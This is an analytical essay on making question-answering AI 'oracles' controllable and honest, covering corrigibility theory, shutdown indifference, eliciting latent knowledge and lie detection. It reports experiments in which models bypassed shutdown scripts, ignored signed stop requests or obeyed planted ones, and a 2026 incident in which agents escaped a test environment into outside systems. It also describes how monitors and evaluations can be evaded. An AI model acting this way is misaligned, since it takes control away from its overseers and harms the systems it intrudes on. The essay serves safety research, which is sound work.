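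That barrier may not be very high, given how easily people have added tools and further training to predictors. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the LawZero researcher Yoshua Bengio, reports that Bengio now believes his honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, the design could provide the agents that critics say the world wants. But an employee who wanted a dangerous agent could then also build one from the predictor, without the guarantees.

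### Agency as a matter of degree

LawZero has since replaced the yes-or-no question about goals with three separate scales. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the predictor that LawZero is building, call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them:

- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
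- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason, and to do so efficiently.

Researchers argue that removing any one of an AI's intelligence, affordances (its means of acting on the world) or goal-directedness substantially reduces the danger. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. An oracle needs some affordances to answer questions, so its safety depends mostly on limiting its goal-directedness.

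Fornasiere and colleagues' example of a system without goals is a classifier trained by log likelihood. For each case, the classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Suppose 20 per cent of a group of similar scans show a tumour. The classifier gets its best average score by giving a tumour a probability of 20 per cent, so the training rewards it only for reporting the frequency. If the developers give tumours double weight, the best answer becomes 2*f*/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the true frequency, and the classifier learns to report 33 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues say that this second classifier has a preference. A preference about labels is very different from wanting patients to have tumours, but the example shows how a designer's choice can push a system away from simply reporting what it has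 observed.

On this account, Yudkowsky was right that a good answer takes powerful selection, but this selection is part of intelligence and doesn't imply a preference about the world. Fornasiere and colleagues also deliberately give up one of his subgoals. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system would average over both instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them. It would therefore remain ignorant of anything that only an experiment could reveal.

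A critic of LawZero's approach objected that the line between systems with goals and systems without them is much less sharp than it looks. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. But a developer could train a system only to classify chess moves by quality. If someone labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" and plays the top-rated one each turn, the classifier becomes a chess player with no change to the model. By the same reasoning, anyone can describe a language model as merely predicting the next word, however it behaves.

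The objection is right about the complete system. A classifier and a program that plays its highest-rated move together make a chess player, and it doesn't matter to the opponent which part contains the goal. But the classifier alone still differs from an agent. If the operator announced that he would now play the *lowest*-rated move, an agent that wanted to win would start giving its best moves the lowest ratings. The classifier would keep rating good moves highly, and the combined system would lose. The classifier's ratings don't depend on how people use them, whereas an agent chooses its outputs to get a result and will adjust them if people try to prevent it.

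It is harder to say whether a superhuman system would keep this property. The same critic expected a powerful enough predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thought that errors in its model of the world could act like persistent goals. A defender of the approach replied that the risk depends on the training. At one extreme, developers could train a system on a company's share price, with many actions a second over several years, and would almost certainly get a powerful agent. At the other, they could score each output on its own, without regard to what it caused. The defender conceded that an agent might still appear by accident, but saw no reason to think this equally likely under both kinds of training.

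Agency is useful, so the less agentic kind of training may produce less ability for the same computing power. If it does, developers who need a certain level of ability will have to use more computing power. The larger scale might make the system more likely to develop goals, which would cancel some of the benefit of training it this way.

### Goals in models that only predict

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed, at least as a predictor of the text it learned from. But they add that when people generate text from it, the model often behaves like an agent because it imitates text written by humans, who are agents. This is especially true when the prompt sets up a goal. For example, if the prompt is the first half of a story about a swindler, a good prediction of the second half will contain a competent swindle.

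When a model imitates a character, the goal belongs to the character and can disappear when the prompt changes. It would be evidence of the model's own goal if, for example, the model distorted its predictions in many unrelated contexts in a way that made later text easier to predict, even though its current predictions got worse. Imitated goals aren't evidence of this, so they don't confirm Yudkowsky's argument, which is about goals that arise from the work of answering. They don't refute it either, because these models may not yet be capable enough for the later steps of the argument to apply.

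Most chatbots are poor evidence on whether a system can answer questions without having goals of its own, because developers usually train them further to follow instructions or to earn people's approval. Fornasiere and colleagues say that either kind of training can easily make a predictor goal-directed. When a chatbot flatters a user or pursues a task too eagerly, the cause could be the later training, the human writing it learned from, or both.

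A model can do harm by imitating a goal it does not have. A doctor who asks about a drug and gets an answer in the style of a sales brochure is being steered, even if the model has no goal of selling anything. LawZero's main remedy is to label its training text by source, so that the model learns what people claimed separately from what is true. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop users from asking about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Taken literally, that rule would exclude a large share of the questions a general oracle is needed for, since economics and politics are mostly about what agents will do.

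## What reliable control of a question-answering system requires

Developers who train an oracle may hope that it has no goals of its own, but they need some way to control it in case it does. "Reliably controllable" is too vague to test, so it helps to break it into five conditions:

1. The oracle stops when its operators tell it to.
2. It does nothing to keep them from telling it to stop, or to keep the instruction from working.
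3. It carries no plan over from one question to the next.
4. It works only on the question in front of it.
5. The other four conditions still hold when the system becomes more capable, and when nobody is testing it.

Operators can test the first condition by telling the oracle to stop halfway through an answer. The second is much harder to test, because an oracle that has talked its operators out of stopping it never receives a stop instruction that it could disobey. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how seven current models respond to stop requests in *ShutdownMod*, and they concede that an agent that manipulated its operator this way would score as fully compliant. Operators have most reason to worry about this kind of resistance, because an oracle can do little except talk.

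### Resetting and short horizons

The 2012 design lets operators wipe the oracle between questions, which helps meet the third condition. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested doing this after every answer, so that each question goes to a copy in the same starting state.

Resetting removes plans from the machine's memory, but a plan can also be in the text that the machine reads. If a doctor pastes yesterday's answer into today's question, the new copy can pick up any plan the old one wrote there. Experiments by Biyani and colleagues show something like this in a harmless form. In one set, the researchers gave models recordings of real developers' programming sessions, which the models had no memory of, and then told the models to stop. A small share of the responses did not comply, and about a quarter of those put finishing the task first, which suggests that the models had taken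 on the unfinished job by reading about it.

Resetting the oracle does not change its aims. If training gave it an aim concerning the world, every fresh copy has the same aim, and identical copies may act on the same plan without communicating. Resetting is also inconvenient, because a doctor, for example, has to explain her patient's history again each time.

A related method is to make the oracle value only the near future. Designers can give it an aim that expires at a fixed time, or they can discount later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for only *γ*ᵗ of its value, with *γ* between 0 and 1. If each step is a minute and *γ* is 0.5, a reward an hour away counts for about one part in 10¹⁸. An escape that takes an hour to produce a reward is then almost worthless to the oracle, provided that rewards have an upper limit, since a large enough reward could outweigh the discount.

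But steep discounting also makes the oracle disregard later harm. If recommending a drug gets a good score today but the drug damages the patient's liver next month, the oracle has no incentive to mention the damage. And discounting doesn't prevent harm that comes quickly, such as an answer that persuades its reader at once.

### Telling a system to stay in its box

A short instruction such as "use this computer, answer this question and affect nothing else" is not enough to meet the fourth condition. A ban on every side effect fails for the reasons given in the previous section. A ban limited to the box needs a definition of the box, which the designers have to write in terms of their own understanding of the world.

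Suppose the designers define the box as a region of space and forbid the oracle to move any particle outside it. Later the oracle arrives at a better physical theory, in which fields that extend everywhere are fundamental and particles are only a convenient approximation. It must then translate the instruction into the new theory, and several translations fit equally well. One forbids all computation, because every change in a field spreads. Another permits radio signals, because the instruction mentioned only particles. The instruction doesn't determine which translation the oracle should adopt, and the designers may not know that the question has come up.

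A box can leak even without any change in physics. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) mentions an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The program found this channel, which the researchers hadn't thought of, by trying many designs and keeping what worked, without any understanding of radio.

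### Making shutdown worth as much as continuing

An off switch would limit the damage from all these gaps if the oracle left the switch alone. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would treat this as a minor obstacle and take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

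Soares and colleagues developed the idea as part of a wider study of corrigibility, a system's cooperation with attempts to correct it or switch it off. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, builds only successors that also shut down when the button is pressed, and otherwise pursues its normal aim.

The method can be worked through with an oracle that expects 10 units of utility from continuing to answer questions and 0 from being shut down. Its operators are as likely as not to press the button. The oracle can say nothing about this, or it can add a passage to its answer that makes them almost certain not to press, or one that makes them almost certain to press. Either passage spoils the answer slightly and takes 1 unit off the value of continuing. Its expected utility, to the nearest unit, depends on what the designers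 have made shutdown worth:

| Value of shutdown | Says nothing | Talks operators out of it | Provokes them into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |
| Adjusted to match continuing | 10 | 9 | 9 |

In the first row, the oracle does best by manipulating its operators into leaving it on, and in the second, by manipulating them into switching it off. In the third, it does best by saying nothing, because its prospects are equally good whether or not they press, and manipulating them would lose it a unit.

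The adjustment has to change as the oracle's prospects change. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a new reason to stay on. Let *U*_N be the normal utility function and *U*_S one that rewards shutting down. After an action *a*, the agent receives *U*_N if nobody presses the button and *U*_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*_S | pressed, *a*]

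The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from continuing. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown itself. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this utility function shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button, and that it won't sacrifice anything just to change the chance of a press. Designers can use the same method to make an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer.

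### What indifference leaves unsolved

The same proof implies that if the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press, it also won't give up any to make sure that a press works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery. Suppose software that ignores the stop button is worth 10 to the agent, and software that obeys it is worth 9.99 because it takes a little longer to write. The agent chooses the first, however low a value *U*_S assigns to machinery that can't be stopped, because *f* exactly offsets the loss.

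An oracle has no machinery of its own, but people will ask it to write programs. If a hospital asks for software to control its drug pumps, an indifferent oracle has no reason to add even one line that makes the pumps stop when the oracle stops. Its operators could require that line, but only if they know to ask for it.

The other flaw is that an indifferent agent behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to arrange presses in advance. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10. Because *f* also credits the agent with 10 when the button is pressed, the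 agent builds the arm. An oracle could do the same without an arm by writing something alarming whenever it expected a poor score, so that its operators switched it off.

Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expectation differently might fix the coin problem, but that the problem of successors was harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also noted that nobody had properly defined "shut down" for a capable agent. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that has started to construct a building should drop the controls at once or make the site safe first. Shutdown is much easier to define for an oracle. Their example of an easy case is an agent on a single computer that has hardly interacted with the world, which can save its state and cut the power.

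Some later proposals instead give the AI the goal of being shut down. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends such a design, in which an AI that works out how to escape human control switches itself off. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, describes a similar proposal by Vincent Conitzer, in which a system too weak to reach the off switch pursues a secondary goal of doing useful work. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this problem not so serious, but it is more troublesome for an oracle than for most machines, because an oracle can get someone to press the button only through its answers.

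### Ranking obedience above usefulness

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the most complete guarantee in recent theory. It ranks five utilities instead of balancing two against each other. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the agent can't make up for disobedience by doing the task better. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough in the most favourable case.

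Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone and say only true things. If developers can only train approximate versions of the five utilities, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the error in those approximations.

The result for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires each safety margin, which is a measure of the gaps between the weights, to be larger than

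2*B*_max × *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

where *B*_max is the largest total utility available in one round and *γ* is the discount factor. But the definitions of the margins imply that the smallest of them is always less than a fifth of *B*_max. The condition can therefore hold only if *γ* is below 1/11, which means that the agent values each round at less than a tenth of the one before. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps as *γ* approaches 1, but this can't help, because larger weights raise *B*_max too. The bound on violations also loosens very quickly. With *γ* at 1/12 and only five rounds, it multiplies the error by more than 22,000, before a further factor that depends on the margins.

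An oracle that answers one question and is then reset could work with such a short horizon, but an agent that runs a business hardly could. The single-round theorem roughly describes the oracle's situation. This difference is one of the better technical reasons to think an oracle is easier to control than a free agent.

Nayebi's control theorem assumes that designers have already solved a large part of the specification problem. Its third utility gives +1 only if every sentence the assistant utters is true of the actual state of the world, so someone must supply a test of truth that works on the oracle's answers. Nayebi suggests checking facts against retrieved documents, but this would be little use for claims about a drug that nobody has made before.

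Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that breaks them if and only if the program halts, and no general method can tell which programs halt. The result doesn't rule out a proof that one particular oracle obeys the rules. Nayebi also shows that checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible, which again favours a system that gives its answer and stops.

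It is unclear whether systems remain corrigible as they become more capable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that training tends to produce agents with settled goals, and that such agents have no reason to defer to people. The paper contrasts this with alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that a roughly corrigible system tends to become more corrigible. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could produce this effect, if what the system learns carries over to unfamiliar situations. According to *The Veto Variable*, no existing result shows which view is right.

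### How current models respond to being stopped

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theory shows as much as people think. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but an agent may have several goals, and respect for what people want could be one of them. His dog wants to eat something it finds on a walk, yet drops it when he asks. Similarly, a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be bad, and an agent that cares about bad outcomes should take it into account. This is a fair criticism of the step from "shutdown would interrupt the goal" to "the agent will resist". But it relies on the agent caring about human preferences, and an oracle's designers hoped they wouldn't have to build those in.

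The best-known experiment is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). In Thorstad's account, they gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent once the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

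Thorstad points out that nothing serious was at stake in these tests, that most of the resistance came from one model, and that a DeepMind team eliminated it in three models by explaining how to shut down. The models had instructions to finish a task, and many seem to have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to it. This is weak evidence of a drive to survive, but stronger evidence that an instruction to finish a task can override an off switch when nobody has said which takes priority.

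Biyani and colleagues ran a broader test in October 2026. They inserted 63,000 stop requests at various points in recordings of programming work and let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the real operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. Some models confirmed that the signature was valid and carried on anyway. One model, warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

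Biyani and colleagues also ran the second set of tasks without signatures, and planted fake stop requests in files that the models read during their work:

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
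| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests to stop were unsigned, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for anybody. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Part of the apparent resistance therefore comes from uncertainty about who is giving the order, which developers can reduce with ordinary security engineering. The remaining failures are few, but they still matter if a great deal might depend on the system.

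All these figures come from tests, and the fifth condition is about what happens outside them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the standard tasks. For the developers' sessions it was 0.79 with the stop request included, close to the 0.81 they gave to transcripts of real use. Tests built from real work are therefore harder to distinguish from real use, at least for an outside judge, though the models under test may notice clues that the judges missed.

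### The incidents of 2026 and the pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity exam. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the agents then got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were working on their assigned task but went far outside the area where they were allowed to work, which is a failure of the fourth condition.

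OpenAI's first response came close to turning its agents into oracles. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any work that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Without these abilities, a model can do little more than return text. OpenAI later restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

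On 18 August, OpenAI announced further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It also extended its monitoring. Automated classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

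None of these measures depends on the model's cooperation. *The Law of Stop* argues that regulators should take the same approach, because nothing inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop. It recommends requiring limits on what a system may do before anyone needs to stop it, and outside controls that work whether or not it complies. An oracle is already limited by design to answering questions, but someone could still act on a harmful answer, and an outside control would have to detect the harm in the text.

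### The people who ask and the people who compete

The signature tests show that a system also needs some way to identify whose instructions count. An oracle's developers have to decide who may ask it questions as well as who may stop it. The doctor may need permission to ask about any drug, but not to turn off the oracle for the whole hospital. Someone planning a poisoning could ask many of the same questions, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave such misuse outside their safety argument.

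Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy his conditions of control and still do more harm than good. He guarantees a benefit only if a vigilant human switches the system off whenever letting it act has a worse expected result than stopping it. If a superhuman oracle proposes a treatment plan, the doctor must therefore judge an answer that she requested because she couldn't work it out herself.

Precautions also cost money and take time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the company would accept slower development to meet higher standards. Competitors don't have to make the same choice, and the trade publication PYMNTS described Meta in a headline as speeding up while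 OpenAI slowed down.

Thorstad calls this kind of drawback a safety tax. His example is a method that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also gives up rewards that it could reach only by running for longer. This tax would be smaller for an oracle, because a single answer seldom needs a long run, but other safety taxes would be larger, because resets discard useful context and human approval takes time. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that failing to make an agent corrigible seemed reason enough to abandon a project. A company that followed this advice would bear all the losses from stopping, while its competitors could carry on with the same kind of system.

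## How to specify a true and useful answer

Even if developers could control an oracle completely, they would still have to tell it what to do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noticed in 2012 that telling it to "answer truthfully" leads to a dilemma. If a doctor asks whether a drug will cure her patient, the strictly true answer depends on whether he takes every tablet, what else he catches and many other things that nobody can know yet. A strictly truthful oracle will therefore answer "undetermined" to nearly every question. Developers can push it towards simpler answers, but if they push too hard, it will say "yes" or "no" where neither is right.

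The designers might try to avoid the choice by letting the oracle answer at full length and having a second AI translate the answer into something the doctor can use. But the second AI would have to decide which conditions to leave out, which is the decision the designers didn't know how to specify. It would also have to be capable enough to understand the full answer. The doctor can't read the original to check the translation, so she would depend on two AIs instead of one.

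Asking for a probability helps more. "There is a 70 per cent chance that this drug will cure him" is neither evasive nor falsely definite. But someone must first define a cure precisely enough that everyone can later agree on whether it happened, for example as no detectable tumour after five years. If the doctor asks why the drug might fail, a probability doesn't answer the question. Probabilities therefore solve the dilemma for forecasts of well-defined events, but not for explanations or plans.

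### Rewarding an honest probability

An oracle trained to give probabilities will give its real ones only if the training rewards them. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what it believes. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the oracle believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, its expected loss is

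*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The oracle's report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the report matches the belief. The table shows the expected loss for an oracle whose belief is 0.7, both under this rule and under one that uses the plain difference instead of the squared one.

| Reported probability | Expected loss, squared difference | Expected loss, plain difference |
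|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an oracle is scored by the plain difference between the probability it states and the outcome, it does best by claiming to be certain. A designer who chose that rule because it looked simpler would be training the oracle to exaggerate its confidence.

The Brier score also rewards an oracle for finding out more. Suppose a drug cures 70 per cent of patients. An oracle that reports 0.7 for everybody has an average loss of 0.21. If it can tell which three quarters of patients have a 90 per cent chance of being cured and which quarter have a 10 per cent chance, and it reports those probabilities, its average loss falls to 0.09. The score therefore gives it no incentive to report the general rate when it has better information about a patient.

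These results assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption examined in a later section. They also assume that somebody observes the outcome. The doctor can find out whether her patient recovered, but not whether he would have lived longer on the other drug. Developers can only score the answer to a question like that against somebody's opinion, and the rule then rewards the oracle for predicting the opinion. If the oracle assigns a 40 per cent probability to a drug being safe but predicts that 95 per cent of expert reviewers will call it safe, it scores best by reporting 95 per cent.

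### What the oracle believes and what a person would conclude

An oracle is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define both terms formally and show that an oracle can be one without being the other. For example, an oracle that mistakenly believes a harmful drug is safe, and says so, is honest but not truthful. If it believes a safe drug is harmful but calls it safe, it is truthful but not honest. For questions that people can't check, honesty is the more realistic aim, because the oracle only has to report what it already believes.

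*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why even this is hard to train. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. The predictor could forecast that footage correctly only if its calculations somehow included the tampering, so in a sense it contains the information about what happened.

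The obvious remedy is to add a part called a reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" Developers can train it only on cases they understand, such as ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would get all of these right:

- A **direct translator** puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
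- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers throughout training, so they get the same scores. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes by the people who label the training cases favour the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes and so scores better than the direct translator. In medicine, a human simulator would call a drug safe whenever the trial data would convince a doctor that it was.

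Researchers have looked for another property that would distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator. One suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary as required but be no more honest.

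Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the problem: no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. In their example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers have the same measurements, so they can mark its answers about rainfall, but nobody has measured the sunshine. The AI may be able to infer the sunshine from the measurements, but the developers' feedback can't depend on it directly.

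Better instruments can let evaluators check answers they would otherwise have to take on trust. For example, astronomers could only infer that Neptune existed until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But people want a superhuman oracle largely for questions that their instruments can't settle.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty that training will produce an honest system, but training might still do so with high probability. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine how a system reaches its answers.

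Bengio (2025) offers a partial answer in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He proposes training a predictor on statements whose truth is certain, then having it label new statements true, false or unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the worst it will do is answer "unknown" when it could have said more, so people can trust its confident answers. They can ask about an uncertain event by asking, for example, whether its probability lies between 0.90 and 0.95, since that claim is either true or false.

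Bengio's proposal accepts the "undetermined" side of the 2012 dilemma. This is tolerable when the predictor vets another AI's actions, because operators can refuse any action it is unsure about. An undetermined answer is less useful to a doctor who has to choose a treatment today. The proposal also relies on words keeping their meaning when the predictor applies them to facts that nobody has labelled. If "safe" came to mean "would convince a doctor", the predictor could be confident and wrong. Bengio has argued against this possibility but said he couldn't completely rule it out.

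### Getting models to report what they know

Researchers can measure how well a method elicits knowledge only if they already have the right answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore planted the knowledge themselves, by training models to use a secret but deny having it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective methods gave the model the opening words of a text to continue, which often led it to reveal the secret.

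Secrets planted in a model may be easier to extract than ones that arise naturally. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor sensitive political topics. The models sometimes answered correctly anyway, so they evidently had the knowledge. The researchers used 90 questions on which one of the models, Qwen3-32B, had been especially inaccurate, and graded the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

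Three methods reduced false answers most reliably: having the model continue plain text instead of a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated topics. None of them eliminated false answers. But when the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether the answers it had just given were false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This suggests that how people ask can matter as much as what the model knows.

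*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to get more honest reports from the model itself. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about how the model behaves in its usual role as an assistant. They trained the observer only for accuracy, so it had no reward for pleasing users. They tested it on five kinds of misbehaviour that its training hadn't covered, including lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5.

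| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained in the same way to report on itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Larger outside models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

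The low scores in the last row suggest that the observer does well partly because it shares a network with the assistant, not just because of its training examples. Letting it reason before answering didn't help: it scored only 0.823. The result for cheating on programming tasks is based on just 40 cases.

This is encouraging evidence that honesty about checkable questions can carry over to unfamiliar ones. But all the questions concerned the model's own behaviour, which researchers can check by running it again. In one part of the training, they edited a prompt, counted how often the assistant behaved in a certain way, and used the Brier score to reward the observer for predicting that frequency. A doctor can't repeat a patient's illness to see how a different treatment would have worked. The experiment therefore shows that a scoring rule can produce honest reports when the answers can be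 checked, but it doesn't test whether a model would be as honest about facts that nobody can observe.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation by withholding the right answers during training. Some of their methods searched a model's internals for a pattern that separates statements from their opposites. Others learned from easy questions and applied the result to hard ones, as the diamond's reporter would have to.

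The methods often found something other than truth. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, which is now old, so the methods might work better on newer models. But Canavan and colleagues point out that nobody would notice such a failure in real use, where there is no answer key.

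A lie detector can also seem more accurate than it is. An earlier study reported a detector that caught at least 96 per cent of lies while raising false alarms on 1 per cent of honest answers. When *Did you lie?* (2026) repeated the work and corrected an error in the released code, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a detector with that detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 73 lies and 999 honest answers in every 100,000, so about 14 in 15 alarms would be false.

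### Checking a sample and comparing oracles

Operators could instead judge an oracle by its record. Suppose they check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is 5 per cent when *e* is about 0.3 per cent. The operators can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If their checks catch only half of all errors, the limit doubles to about 0.6 per cent.

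This is good evidence for an oracle that makes honest mistakes. But an oracle that lies on one question in 100,000 has a 99 per cent chance of passing the test. The operators would have to check about 300,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A dishonest oracle can also save its lies for the questions that matter most, whereas honest mistakes are usually scattered across many questions.

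The sample can also miss the most important questions, because it can include only those whose answers operators can verify. A human simulator would answer those correctly too, so a perfect record on them doesn't show how the oracle behaves on the others.

Comparing several oracles extends the check to questions that people can't answer. If three oracles are each wrong on 1 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only one question in a million. But the errors may not be independent. If a flaw in their shared training data misleads all three on one question in 1,000, they will agree on a wrong answer about a thousand times as often. Three human simulators would also agree, because they would all predict the same human mistake. And oracles with the same harmful aim, like the reset copies in the previous section, might tell the same lies.

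Casademunt and colleagues compiled their list of facts with a comparison like this. They kept a fact only if an uncensored OpenAI model stated it in at least 3 of 20 answers and a Google model confirmed it. The comparison could expose the Chinese models' censorship because OpenAI and Google hadn't trained their models to censor the same things. Such differences are harder to get from copies or parts of one model. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 predictors drawn from the same model, and the combination resisted some misleading cues but was still unreliable.

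### When a true answer helps the wrong person

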